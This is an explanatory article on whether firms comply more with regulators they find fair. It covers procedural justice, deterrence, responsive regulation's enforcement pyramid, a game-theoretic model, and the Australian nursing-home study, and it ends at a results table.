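# Firms' perceived fairness of regulators and corporate regulatory compliance

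## What does it mean for a firm to find its regulator fair?

A firm complies with regulation when it meets the requirements the law places on it. Governments set up regulators such as tax offices, mine inspectorates, environmental agencies and competition authorities to secure compliance. Regulators cannot watch every firm all the time, so compliance depends heavily on what managers do when no inspector is present. Some researchers, many of them psychologists and criminologists, think managers comply more readily if they believe the regulator treats them fairly. Others, closer to economics, think managers comply when breaking the rule would cost more than it brings in.

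Suppose two food factories break the same hygiene rule. At the first, the inspector listens to the manager's explanation, corrects an error in her own notes and agrees a plan with a date for the repairs. At the second, the inspector writes out a fine and leaves. Kristina Murphy, who studies tax enforcement, describes the aim of enforcement as gaining future compliance from offenders, and adds that it should not alienate them. By that standard, next year matters more than the day of the visit, but it isn't obvious which factory will comply then. The first manager may cooperate because the inspector listened to her, or she may conclude that violations go unpunished. The second may resent the fine, or he may take care to avoid another.

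The first inspector both listened and held back the fine, so if the first factory does better, the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference. Researchers who compare real regulators face the same problem.

### Six facets of a fair procedure

Research on the subject started with courtrooms. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker asked American students to imagine various conflicts and compare ways of settling them. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field, reports that a strong majority thought it fairest for a neutral third party to decide after an advocate for each side had argued. Thibaut and Walker explained the preference by separating process control, the chance to present evidence and arguments, from decision control, power over the result. The parties in this arrangement give up decision control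 but keep process control, which later writers often call "voice".

Gerald Leventhal came to fairness by another route. *Organizational Justice*, a survey of research on fairness at work, places his 1980 list of criteria in the study of how organisations allocate resources. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice*, put the two approaches together, and Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, adapted the result to business regulation. In this literature procedural justice means the fairness of how an authority reaches and carries out a decision, whatever the decision turns out to be. It has six facets, shown here with invented examples:

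| Facet | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The regulator treats similar firms alike | Two bakeries with the same blocked fire exit receive the same order |
| Accuracy | The regulator does what it takes to get the decision right | An inspector takes a second water sample before recording a spill |
| Correctability | The firm has a way to get a wrong or unfair decision changed | A haulage company appeals to an official who had no part in its rating |
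| Control, or voice | The firm can put its case and have the regulator consider it | A mine manager explains an odd gas reading before the inspector writes the report |
| Impartiality | The regulator shows no bias for or against anyone | A foreign-owned shop gets no more visits than its local rival |
| Ethicality | The regulator respects the firm's rights | Investigators take only the files that their warrant covers |

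These labels are less precise than they look in a table. Leventhal defined ethicality as agreement with general standards of fairness and morality, which is barely narrower than fairness itself. Tyler measured it by asking people whether the authorities had been polite and had shown concern for their rights. Makkai and Braithwaite kept concern for rights but left out politeness, because they considered courtesy different from justice. Control is also imprecise. Tyler asked people how much opportunity they had to present their case and how much influence they had over the decision, found that the answers were closely correlated (.56, where 1 would be a perfect match), and combined them. A high score for voice may therefore partly reflect whether people got the decision they wanted.

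The facets can also conflict. Tyler gives the example of criminal sentencing, where a magistrate can fit the punishment to the defendant only if free to give different sentences for the same crime. An inspector who allows a struggling firm an extra six months for repairs may have judged that firm's situation correctly, but its competitor will still call the treatment inconsistent. In their 1982 book *Going by the Book*, Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan criticized "regulatory unreasonableness", the foolish results when officials apply a uniform rule to a site where it makes no sense. They wanted inspectors to use more discretion, which can make enforcement less consistent.

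### Fairness, favourable outcomes and leniency

People's judgments of whether a procedure is fair are only partly related to whether they like the result. Tyler analysed interviews from 1984 with 652 Chicago residents who had dealt with the police or the courts in the previous year. Those with better outcomes tended to judge both their outcomes and the procedures fairer, but the average correlation was .34, which leaves many people who lost but thought the process fair, or won but thought it unfair. After Tyler had allowed for how favourable the outcome and treatment were, judgments of fairness explained a further 24% or so of the variation in people's satisfaction and their views of the authorities, while favourability added about 1% after he had allowed for fairness.

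All of those answers came from the same interviews, and a contented person may answer every question favourably. MacCoun takes this worry seriously and looks for evidence from behaviour instead. The best case he reports is a 1993 study by Allan Lind and colleagues of non-binding arbitration in American federal courts, where litigants could accept the arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. Their decision to accept was more strongly related to how fair they judged the procedure to be (a standardised coefficient of .47) than to the size of the award (.20). Makkai and Braithwaite describe the participants as corporate agents, so the result is more relevant to firms than the Chicago interviews are.

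*High procedural fairness* summarises research showing that employees' support for a decision depends less on whether it favours them when they think the procedure was fair. If the same holds for managers, a regulator's fairness should matter most when its decision goes against the firm.

Leniency concerns how hard a decision falls on the firm, so it belongs with outcomes. A strict regulator can be fair if it hears the manager, checks the facts, fines every firm the same amount for the same fault and explains how to appeal, while a lenient one can be unfair, for instance if it overlooks violations at a large employer whose director the chief inspector knows socially. Makkai and Braithwaite quote a New Jersey nursing-home inspector on why homes rarely appeal a ban on new admissions, a severe penalty. The home can get the ban lifted by fixing the problem, and "because they control their destiny,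 they don't challenge it." This is one inspector's impression, but it shows how a harsh measure can leave a firm with considerable control. The distinction between leniency and fairness matters for responsive regulation, the theory that a regulator should usually begin with persuasion and escalate if that fails, because it keeps severe sanctions in reserve.

Perceived fairness is a firm's own judgment of how fairly the regulator treats it, and that judgment can also be wrong. MacCoun warns that people can be manipulated because they value having a say and being treated with respect. An agency could hold courteous hearings and change nothing as a result, and managers might still rate it as fair in a survey.

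### Legitimacy as the link to obedience

A fair hearing over last year's violation may affect how a manager responds to next year's rule. The usual explanation is legitimacy, the belief that a regulator or a rule is entitled to be obeyed. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, argue that when authorities act fairly, people come to trust them and feel obliged to obey, and then follow the law without supervision. The main source for this argument is Tyler's book *Why People Obey the Law*, first published in 1990, which drew on a telephone survey of 1,575 Chicago residents, 804 of whom answered again a year later.

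A firm can see its regulator as fair without seeing it as legitimate, or the reverse. The director of a chemicals company might grant that the agency ran its inspection properly and still think the state has no business setting the limit. A manager might believe in food safety law but have just had an appalling inspector.

The chain also may not work equally well for everyone. Tyler and Mentovich argue that fair treatment has its effect because people take it as a sign that they are valued members of the group the authority represents. They cite an experiment in which an experimenter wearing either a Berkeley or a Stanford sweater treated Berkeley undergraduates with disrespect. The students' self-esteem fell only when the sweater was Berkeley's. Managers who see the regulator as an outsider or an opponent may similarly respond little to its courtesy.

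### The rival account: deterrence

Deterrence theory, the competing explanation, does not depend on a sense of belonging. In *Compliance*, Parker and Nielsen summarise it as the claim that people obey the law when the penalty, multiplied by the likelihood of swift detection and conviction, outweighs the gain from breaking it.

Suppose a firm can save $100,000 by skipping a required upgrade, but has a 5% chance of being fined $1 million if it does. The expected fine is 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000, half of the saving, so a firm that cares only about the average result skips the upgrade. To reverse the choice, the regulator has to raise the probability above 10%, raise the fine above $2 million, or raise both by smaller amounts.

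Makkai and Braithwaite use a slightly fuller version, which splits the probability into the chance that the regulator detects the violation and the chance that it then punishes. A 25% chance of detection followed by a 20% chance of punishment gives the same 5%. Where the regulator has several sanctions available, the expected cost becomes

D × (P₁S₁ + P₂S₂ + … + PₖSₖ)

where D is the probability of detection, each P is the probability that a particular sanction follows, and each S is how severe that sanction would be.

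Every term in the formula is something a manager believes. Parker and Nielsen point out that heavy penalties make no difference to managers who have never heard of them or who think the chance of getting caught is slight. If the manager in the example wrongly believes that the chance of a fine is 15%, the expected cost rises to $150,000 and the firm buys the upgrade. Both accounts therefore depend on managers' perceptions, and researchers can test both by asking managers about them.

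On the deterrence account, managers comply because of the consequences they expect. Makkai and Braithwaite set out the procedural justice claim that how fairly an authority has behaved in the past may shape conduct more than expected outcomes do. The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions for a regulator that cuts its inspections. Compliance based on legitimacy should hold up better than compliance based on fear, which should fall once managers notice the cuts. Tyler and Mentovich go further and argue that threats gradually crowd out people's existing willingness to comply, though they grant that deterrence can change behaviour substantially under the right conditions.

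Both can be true of the same firm, and quite a lot of non-compliance has little to do with either. A firm that has never heard of a rule, for example, may break it however fairly the inspector behaves. Parker and Nielsen offer regulators fourteen questions about why a group of firms does or doesn't comply. One is about respect for the regulator, and others cover whether managers know the rule, whether the firm has the money and expertise to follow it, and whether customers or investors care.

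### What counts as compliance

Parker and Nielsen define compliance, in its core sense, as behaviour that obeys a regulatory obligation. They distinguish this from whether the rule achieved its purpose. If a law requires factories to fit a certain filter in order to clean the air, a factory that fits the filter and then doubles its production has obeyed the rule, but the air may be no better. A firm can also comply only on paper, as when a site manager has every worker sign a sheet for safety training that taught them nothing and accidents continue. Beyond-compliance means doing more than the law requires.

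The gap between what a rule says and what it is for is widest where firms can afford good advice. Parker and Nielsen note that money and expertise help a firm to comply, but also to game the law or fight the regulator over what the law means. Tax is the standard example. In *Regulating more effectively*, Murphy discusses aggressive tax planning by middle-income taxpayers, where it is often unclear whether a scheme reduces tax legally or illegally.

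Researchers measure compliance by an inspector's rating, a count of recorded violations, the manager's own report or the manager's statement of what they would do, and each of these can mislead. In the first wave of Tyler's Chicago survey, all 1,575 respondents said they had never taken inexpensive items from a shop without paying. This was not believable for a large city, so Tyler added finer grades of "almost never" for the second wave. Official records can mislead because an inspector on friendly terms with a firm may leave small faults unrecorded, which makes a partnership approach look successful even if the firm's conduct has not changed. Managers can also say they would comply without having to do so.

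### Who in the firm does the judging

A firm's opinions of its regulator are those of the people who work there, and they may disagree. The site manager walks round with the inspector. The compliance officer, who makes sure the company follows the rules, reads the agency's letter and drafts the reply. The chief executive may meet nobody from the agency and still decide what the company spends on repairs. MacCoun reports that lawyers in arbitration thought the process somewhat fairer than their clients did, although both judged it on similar grounds. In Loretta Stalans and Allan Lind's study of tax audits, taxpayers and their professional representatives both cared about dignified treatment, but the representatives gave more weight to the result. Compliance officers may therefore express less feeling about fairness in a survey than site managers would.

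In a small organisation the problem is smaller, because the person who deals with the inspectors also runs the place. Makkai and Braithwaite studied small organisations of this sort, Australian nursing homes, and treated each home's director of nursing as its chief executive. But a new director does not take on the old one's grievances, and of the 341 homes that inspectors visited twice, mostly 18 to 20 months apart, 103 changed director between visits.

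Nursing homes also suited a test of procedural justice because Makkai and Braithwaite had already found that calculations of expected cost did not generally explain compliance in that industry, so something else might.

A manager who resents a regulator may act on that resentment through the firm's budget. The head of an American nursing-home trade association told Makkai and Braithwaite that an administrator who thinks a fine unfair won't take the money out of profits or his own salary. Instead, "he'll spite the bureaucrats by cutting the meat and eggs expenditure" and blame them for what the patients suffer. The remark is weak evidence of how often this happens, since a trade association has an obvious interest in telling regulators that fines hurt patients. But it shows how a manager could pass a penalty on to other people, which a lone offender can't do through a budget. Goodwill can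 also affect a manager's decisions. A manager who trusts the inspector may report a fault early or pay for a repair before the deadline. Parker and Nielsen add that firms are likely to heed a regulator's advice only if they respect the adviser's expertise and good faith.

Makkai and Braithwaite cite several studies based on observation and interviews, including Bardach and Kagan's book, in which managers' sense of injustice weakened their commitment to comply. Such studies can show that this happens, but not how much it affects compliance across an industry. Makkai and Braithwaite presented their own study, of nursing homes, as the first to test the idea quantitatively on corporate compliance. Twenty-two years later, Cohen, Vandenbergh and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* that nobody had yet tested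 Tyler's theory with corporate malfeasance as the outcome. Both claims can be true only if a nursing home's failure to meet a care standard doesn't count as corporate malfeasance.

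## How is the enforcement pyramid meant to win compliance?

Regulators and the academics who study them long argued over whether firms comply because they fear punishment or because officials persuade them. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) thought this argument had become unproductive and asked when a regulator should punish and when it should persuade. Their answer was the enforcement pyramid, an ordered set of responses that runs from frequent persuasion at the base to rare, severe sanctions at the top.

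### From persuasion to the loss of a licence

Suppose a metal-plating works lets solvent run into a storm drain. An inspector who follows the pyramid first explains the rule and tries to persuade the manager to repair the pipework. If the drain still leaks at the next visit, the agency sends a warning letter. It then moves to a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a plant shutdown or temporary licence suspension, and finally permanent loss of the licence. The agency takes each step only after the previous one has failed, so few firms reach the upper levels. Ayres and Braithwaite care more about the pyramid's shape than about the particular sanctions. They offer this version as one example, which might suit workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes but wouldn't suit banking.

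The agency moves up the pyramid when the firm refuses to put things right and back down when it starts to cooperate. Once the works has fixed the drain and shown that it means to keep it fixed, the agency goes back to talking and forgives the old offence. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat. A player cooperates at first, retaliates when the other side cheats, and resumes cooperation when the cheating stops. Ayres and Braithwaite also considered a vindictive version, in which the agency answers each lapse with several punishments. They rejected it because punishing people who now obey the law undermines the state's legitimacy.

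The middle levels of the pyramid matter as much as the top. An agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, because the public would find the penalty absurd for anything but an extraordinary offence. The station's managers know this, so the threat means little to them. Intermediate penalties give the agency a credible response to moderate violations. They also discourage stalling by firms that expect to negotiate, which have a reason to put off compliance because delay postpones the cost and may win concessions. If penalties and inspections increase while a firm holds out, it no longer benefits from delay.

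### Why a severe sanction should help persuasion

The case for the pyramid assumes that managers have mixed motives. Braithwaite interviewed executives and watched inspections in the pharmaceutical, coal and nursing-home industries. In places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, he found nursing-home managers who agreed to expensive improvements and said they did so because it was the law. He also met managers who talked about responsibility and did little. Often the same person was conscientious one month and calculating the next. A calculating manager will take advantage of an agency that relies on persuasion alone, but opening with threats insults a conscientious manager and gives her a reason to fight. Tit-for-tat is supposed to suit both, which is useful because an inspector often can't tell which one he is facing.

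Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate the insult with an imaginary taxpayer called Smith, who misreads the law and claims too large a deduction. If the auditor treats him as a cheat, Smith resists and concentrates on winning, but if the auditor assumes an honest mistake, Smith apologises and offers to repay. The threat of punishment exists in both versions, but the auditor leads with it only in the first. This is a thought experiment, and a less scrupulous Smith might think the friendly auditor is easy to fool.

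A credible threat also reassures firms that already comply. Chester Bowles, who worked in America's wartime price-control agency, guessed that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. He thought the other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the agency convincingly threatened to punish the dishonest 5%. These figures are one official's impressions, though regulation scholars have quoted them for decades. If they are roughly right, punishing evaders improves compliance mainly by persuading the 75% to obey.

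Persuasion can also help an agency to punish, because people tell inspectors who arrive as friendly advisers things they would not tell inspectors who arrive as police. Braithwaite saw many mine safety directors and directors of nursing take an inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on the repair. One nursing-home administrator said of the inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor."

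Severity can make enforcement seem fairer if the agency tries milder measures first. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, restates Braithwaite's claim that people see coercion as more legitimate when the authority has tried dialogue first. A firm that has had an explanation, a warning and time to fix the problem has less reason to call a fine arbitrary. The sequence doesn't guarantee procedural justice, though, because an inspector can follow every step without listening to the manager's side.

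Ayres and Braithwaite also make the bolder prediction that the more severe the sanction at the top, the more of an agency's work will take place at the base. They took the idea from a classification of 96 Australian regulators by Braithwaite and colleagues. One cluster, called "benign big guns", had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks and seize gold. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data couldn't measure how well these agencies achieved their goals, which limits what the pattern can support. A regulator that rarely uses its powers may have an obedient industry, or it may be too timid or too close to the industry to act.

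### Pyramids for whole industries and for good performance

The same reasoning applies to a whole industry. Ayres and Braithwaite would have the government first let an industry regulate itself. If the industry abuses that freedom, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state approves them and steps in when the firm fails to enforce them. The next step is ordinary state rules with discretionary punishment, followed by rules under which officials must punish every violation. Industry associations have a reason to discipline their members, because one firm's cheating can bring heavier regulation on all of them.

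Later Braithwaite and his colleagues added a pyramid of supports alongside the pyramid of sanctions. In his online summary of the theory, Braithwaite describes the aim as finding and expanding strengths. Leading firms set a new standard of self-regulation, and the regulator then helps laggards move towards it. If the plating works in the example developed a solvent-free process, an agency might praise it publicly, then help to pay for a trial at a second site, and then write the process into its industry guidance. Sanctions apply only when a firm falls short of the legal minimum, so supports are mainly a way to encourage firms to exceed it.

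### Partnership as a repeated game

The argument so far relies partly on managers' consciences. The political scientist John Scholz reached nearly the same advice in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) by assuming that firms have no conscience. He treated enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both cheat than if neither does.

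Scholz examined two pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and its agency worked out production changes that cut hydrocarbon emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have, for much less money. In another, the firm fought a similar rule, delayed its own modernisation for years, and finally installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed. Scholz used illustrative annual figures to compare the outcomes. The first cost about $2 million and avoided 100 tons of pollution, while the second cost $3 million and avoided 75 tons.

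Both sides did better by cooperating, but each had to take a risk first, because the firm could have exaggerated its reductions and the agency could have accepted the changes and then demanded the scrubber as well. The firm sent formal letters about its progress, and the agency would discuss them only by telephone. If they had expected to deal with each other only once, distrust would have been safer for both.

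Repetition changes the calculation, and a small example shows how. The payoffs to the firm in each period are invented:

| | Lenient regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Firm evades | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Let d be the weight the firm gives to the next period compared with this one, and q the chance that the regulator detects an evasion. The regulator is lenient until it catches the firm evading, then strict in every later period. A firm that always complies earns R in every period, for a discounted total of R/(1 − d). With R = 3 and d = 0.8, that is 3/0.2 = 15.

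A firm that evades gets 5 straight away. If the regulator catches it, the firm earns 1 in every later period, because under a strict regulator evading still pays slightly better than complying. If the regulator misses it, the firm faces the same choice again. The value of evading, V, is therefore

V = T + d[qP/(1 − d) + (1 − q)V]

Compliance pays when R/(1 − d) is at least as large as V, which rearranges to

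q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P))

The firm gains T − R now by evading, and loses R − P in each later period once the regulator turns strict. With the figures above, the required detection rate is (2 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 2) = 25%. At exactly 25%, evading and complying are both worth 15. If the regulator catches 10% of evasions, evading is worth about 19.3, so the firm evades. At 50%, evading is worth about 11.7, so the firm complies.

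Scholz sets d, the weight a firm gives to the future, at 0.8 for an average industrial company, based on a 20% cost of capital. Firms close to bankruptcy care much less about the future. If d falls to 0.6, the regulator has to catch two-thirds of evasions.

In the example, holding a severe sanction in reserve also lowers the required detection rate. If tougher penalties make life under a strict regulator worse by 2, P falls to −1 and S to −2. The required rate then drops from 25% to 12.5%, while firms that comply are unaffected. But lowering all four payoffs by the same amount would change nothing, because the formula depends only on the gaps between them. Scholz makes the same point about sanctions in his own model. The difference between how the agency treats cooperative and evasive firms is what encourages cooperation.

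Permanent strictness is harsher than anything Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, and Scholz pointed out that a firm on a permanent blacklist has no reason to improve. Under tit-for-tat, the regulator forgives a firm that returns to compliance, which gives the firm a reason to improve but also lets it evade in one period, comply while the regulator is strict in the next, and then evade again. The firm then earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth about 13.9 at d = 0.8 even if the regulator detects every evasion. That is slightly less than the 15 from steady compliance, but more than the 9 that evasion would be worth under permanent strictness and certain detection.

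Now suppose the firm resents how the regulator treats it, even while the regulator is lenient, and so gains less from cooperating. R falls to 2.5 and P stays at 1. The required detection rate becomes (2.5 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 1.5), or about 42%, so a regulator that catches 30% of evasions would have secured compliance before but would not now. Under tit-for-tat, the firm would now evade every other period even if the regulator caught it every time, because doing so is worth 13.9 and steady compliance is worth only 12.5.

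In the original calculation, a firm with no feelings about fairness complied under partnership treatment because leniency was worth keeping. A finding that firms treated as partners comply more therefore doesn't by itself show that managers' sense of fairness played a part. The version with resentment doesn't show this either, because anything else that takes 0.5 off R would have the same effect, such as extra paperwork or an inspector whose inconsistent orders force the firm to do the same job twice. Unfair treatment often costs money as well as causing offence, so managers' ratings of fairness may partly reflect those costs.

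To separate compliance based on legitimacy from compliance based on calculation, researchers need firms that face similar costs and similar chances of detection but differ in how fairly they feel treated. They could also study firms after a regulator cuts its inspections, when compliance based on legitimacy should last longer. Scholz allowed that some firms act from civic duty, but he doubted that duty could explain as much voluntary compliance as researchers had observed. He expected moral commitment to grow after self-interested cooperation had taken hold. If it does, a firm could start complying out of self-interest and continue out of moral commitment, which makes the two motives harder to tell apart in a long-standing relationship with a regulator.

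### Outside groups as a guard against capture

A regulator that works closely with firms is especially exposed to regulatory capture, in which it comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. Scholz's pollution example shows how capture could happen. The agency gains 25 tons of pollution reduction by being strict, whatever the firm does. If going easy on the firm brings political support that the agency values at least as much as 26 tons of reduction, the agency does better by always being lenient, and the firm can safely evade every time. *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness* (Scholz, 1991) sets the enforcement game inside a larger political one. Cooperative enforcement can be more effective but harder for politicians to control, which helps explain why the people a regulation protects may oppose cooperative enforcement.

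Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is "tripartism", which gives citizens' groups a formal part in otherwise private negotiations between agency and firm. In a mine or factory, the third party might be a trade union that checks whether the firm has kept its promises. Braithwaite regards this as central to the theory, and warns that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. Outsiders can also apply pressure that the agency can't. Parker gives the example of a celebrity chef who underpays his restaurant staff. The regulator may not have enough people to audit the books, but employees and unions can expose him and urge banks, investors and customers to withdraw their support until he pays properly.

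*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects the doubts about giving outside groups a role in enforcement. A group with legal powers may turn into a shadow regulator, people will dispute whom it represents, and three-way talks may end in deadlock. The group's presence protects the public from a cosy deal between regulator and firm, but a firm may be less willing to admit a fault in front of an organisation that could take it to court, and persuasion is less useful without that frankness.

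### Mixed signals and missing steps

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, two legal scholars, based their wider criticisms partly on research for Britain's environment and food department in 2005, which included fifty interviews with its staff. They found that several bodies often shared responsibility for enforcing the same rules. Three authorities dealt with cattle identification, for instance. A farmer who hears from all of them may not know whose warning matters, and may think one body's fine is a response to something he agreed with another. Tit-for-tat works only if the firm can see what the regulator is responding to. Baldwin and Black add that competition and the culture of an industry often shape a firm's conduct more than any regulator does, so escalation may have little effect on it.

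Inspectors also need to return often enough to notice whether the firm has changed. Scholz cites Bardach and Kagan's finding that America's workplace safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's milk and dairy inspectorate had one for every 63. The dairy inspectors could play a repeated game, but most workplaces would rarely have met a safety inspector. Scholz treats slow detection as making each round of the game longer. If the regulator takes two years instead of one to find out what a firm has done, the weight on the next round falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and the required detection rate in the invented example rises from 25% to about 56%.

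Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion is cheaper than punishment. A mining inspectorate that prefers to punish will spend more time in court than in mines, whereas one that saves effort on cooperative firms can watch the others more closely. This is a good argument against constant prosecution on the same budget, but it doesn't help much when the agency has too few inspectors to know which firms are cooperating.

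Even an agency that does know may never escalate. According to Baldwin and Black, it may lack the legal power or the money, fear a political backlash, or expect the courts to impose trivial fines. In English fisheries, officials sometimes sent a written warning only if their evidence was likely to stand up in court. A warning then needs almost as much evidence as a prosecution, so the lower steps of the pyramid no longer save the agency much work.

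Bluffing can partly make up for weak penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on Keith Hawkins's 1984 study of British water pollution inspectors, who could threaten polluters with little more than tiny fines. The inspectors talked about the humiliation of a court appearance and acted as if holding out would inevitably end badly. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that one determined, litigious firm could expose such a bluff, and they doubt it would last long in the United States.

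Moving back down the pyramid can be difficult too. Baldwin and Black observe that prosecution may damage the relationship on which persuasion depends. A plant manager with a recent conviction may not believe that the agency has forgiven him, even if its policy is to do so. Ayres and Braithwaite think forgiveness gives firms a reason to reform, but it can do this only if managers believe the agency will forgive them.

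Whether these difficulties make the approach fail is partly an empirical question, and for a long time there was little evidence. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice*, which introduces a 2019 literature review by Jeroen van der Heijden, reports that it is still unknown whether responsive regulation does better on average than the alternatives.

### Does persuasion excuse serious offenders?

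Some objections would stand even if the pyramid worked perfectly. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whose argument Baldwin and Black report, points out that the regulator responds to how cooperative a firm is, regardless of the harm it has done. A company that poisons a river and apologises may get advice while one that argues over a minor paperwork fault is eventually fined. This conflicts with consistency, one of the six facets of procedural justice. The fined firm could reasonably call its treatment unfair and, according to the procedural justice account, might comply less in future.

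Ayres and Braithwaite's partial reply is that compliant firms also feel wronged when cheats go unpunished, and the pyramid does punish persistent cheats. Guidelines could narrow the differences further, for example by setting a minimum penalty for the most harmful violations. Baldwin and Black warn that detailed guidelines can constrain regulators too much, so the conflict between consistency and discretion remains.

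Parker reports a criticism from the left by Steve Tombs and David Whyte, who argue that negotiating enforcement takes the politics out of a real conflict between business and the public. On this view, an inspector and a manager who agree a repair plan are treating what may be a corporate crime as a technical problem. Many commentators add that such talks invite capture and corruption. Defenders answer that the theory never relied on persuasion alone. Ayres and Braithwaite say that profit-seeking firms will exploit a regulator that only persuades, and their pyramid includes prosecution and closure. This answers the charge of softness in principle, but it is less convincing where the upper levels exist only on paper. The defence then depends on whether outside groups can see the negotiations and object to them.

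### When a regulator may start higher

Braithwaite describes starting at the base of the pyramid as a presumption, so a regulator with good reason can start higher up. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss one situation in which persuasion is likely to fail at first, the single encounter, such as when a traveller cheats customs in a country he won't visit again. A calculating offender with no future dealings to protect will cheat every time. They add that the state can afford to punish every such offender only for the most serious offences.

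The other is the owner who cares about neither his duties nor his profits. Some inspectors told Braithwaite of nursing-home proprietors who had let the state close them down because they wouldn't take orders from it. Fines don't deter such owners, so the regulator needs powers to stop them operating, such as taking away the licence or moving the residents out. But Ayres and Braithwaite thought such owners were rare and hard to recognise in advance, and they worried about the harm of labelling an ordinary firm as hopeless, so in most cases they would still try persuasion first. Braithwaite's later work, as Baldwin and Black summarise it, still starts with negotiation but lets the regulator choose the next step according to the firm: more dialogue for the well-meaning, deterrence for the calculating, and removal from the business for the incompetent or irrational.

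Baldwin and Black raise a further exception for risks that could end in catastrophe, where the regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels of the pyramid. Under tit-for-tat, a regulator that always cooperates first loses the first round to any firm that cheats, and recovers by retaliating afterwards. That loss is tolerable when the violation is a leaking drain, but if a dam operator cheats on safety, the valley may flood before the regulator can retaliate.

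## Did nursing homes that felt fairly treated comply more?

Braithwaite tested these ideas in Australian nursing homes after a run of scandals in the 1980s. Residents had lain for hours in urine-soaked sheets, been underfed and developed bed sores the size of a fist. In 1987 the federal government took over most inspections from the states and introduced 31 national standards. These covered outcomes for residents, such as health care, privacy, freedom of choice and safety, rather than inputs, as the old standards had.

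A team of at least two inspectors, one of them a trained nurse, spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home and rated every standard as met, partly met or not met. The team then discussed its provisional ratings with the staff, usually on a second visit. Staff could bring further evidence, and the team often changed a rating as a result. Each home's score, out of 31, was the sum of its ratings.

The researchers studied 410 homes around Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Adelaide. They chose 242 at random, and the other 168 were homes in the same regions that inspectors visited during the study. The average score at the first inspection was 26. Inspectors later returned to 341 of the homes, so the researchers could see which had improved.

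The scores are unusually good data because the inspection teams had to reach a verdict on every standard, whereas a factory inspector who records no fault with a boiler may never have looked at it. Experienced nurses employed by the researchers accompanied the teams to 50 homes and rated them independently, and their scores correlated with the teams' at .93 to .96. A director of nursing's opinion can reasonably stand in for the firm's, because the homes had only about forty employees on average and 76% of the directors agreed that they had the final say on most decisions that mattered.

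### Did directors who feared sanctions comply more?

Braithwaite and Makkai began by testing deterrence in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, using interviews held after the first inspection. They asked directors to imagine that their home kept failing six standards and to estimate the chance that the government would find out. Directors then estimated the chance of each of five sanctions if the home still hadn't fixed the problems a year later, and rated how severe each sanction would be.

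On average, directors put the chance of federal detection at 76% and the chance that the government would then cut off all funding at 42%. Braithwaite and Makkai thought these figures unrealistically high. The directors' ratings of how severe each sanction would be made more sense. Compared with losing federal funding for new admissions, the median director considered losing the home's licence eight times as bad and a prosecution with a $2,000 fine half as bad.

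Contrary to deterrence theory, homes whose directors expected worse consequences from breaking the rules did not comply better. The only belief associated with better compliance was the perceived chance that the state government, which kept some of its old powers, would detect violations. That correlation was tiny (.10 with the official scores) and was no longer significant once the model included all the sanctions together. Neither the perceived likelihood nor the perceived severity of punishment made a detectable difference.

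Braithwaite and Makkai then tried eight other ways to find support for the theory, but none helped much. They asked about detection of a single, temporary lapse instead of six lasting ones. They checked whether fear of sanctions mattered more to directors who had thought about the legal consequences, who were less emotional or who had little belief in the standards. They looked separately at for-profit homes and at the 64 directors who owned all or part of their home. They also grouped the standards by how much it cost to meet them.

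Measurement error may explain some of the failure. A minority of directors told the interviewers that their percentages were wild guesses, and random error of this sort can hide a real effect. Directors who worried more about federal sanctions didn't run more compliant homes, but all the homes were subject to the same sanctions, so the comparison couldn't show whether they would have complied as well without any.

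### Did directors who felt fairly treated improve their homes?

After the second inspection, Makkai and Braithwaite posted a questionnaire to the 238 homes that still had the same director, and 83% replied. They used nine statements to measure consistency, correctability, control, impartiality and ethicality. They measured accuracy from the earlier interviews, in which directors had said how many of the 31 ratings they agreed with.

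Most directors thought well of the inspectors. On average, directors agreed with 28.5 of the 31 ratings, and 84% said the inspection teams had shown no bias against them. Although 71% said the inspectors had taken notice of their comments, only 49% thought those comments had influenced the final ratings. Almost half had no view on how easy it was to get a complaint heard, probably because hardly anyone had made one.

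Perceived fairness did predict directors' satisfaction with the inspection programme. The combined score for five facets of fairness (accuracy did not fit with the others) correlated .54 with satisfaction. The home's compliance score correlated only .01 with satisfaction at the first inspection and .15 at the second, so directors whose homes did badly were almost as likely to approve of the programme as those whose homes did well. Tyler had found much the same in Chicago. In both studies, the same people answered the questions on fairness and satisfaction at the same time, which probably inflates the correlation.

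Makkai and Braithwaite then tested whether homes that felt more fairly treated improved more. For the 192 homes with enough data, they predicted the score at the second inspection, controlling for the first score, the state and several other factors. They included the expected cost of sanctions and the inspectors' use of praise as rival explanations.

| Possible influence | Who reported it | Change in compliance score per point | Standard error |
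|---|---|---|---|
| Overall fairness | Directors | .15 | .20 |
| Expected cost of sanctions | Directors | .01 | .02 |
| Praise | Inspectors | .62 | .19 |

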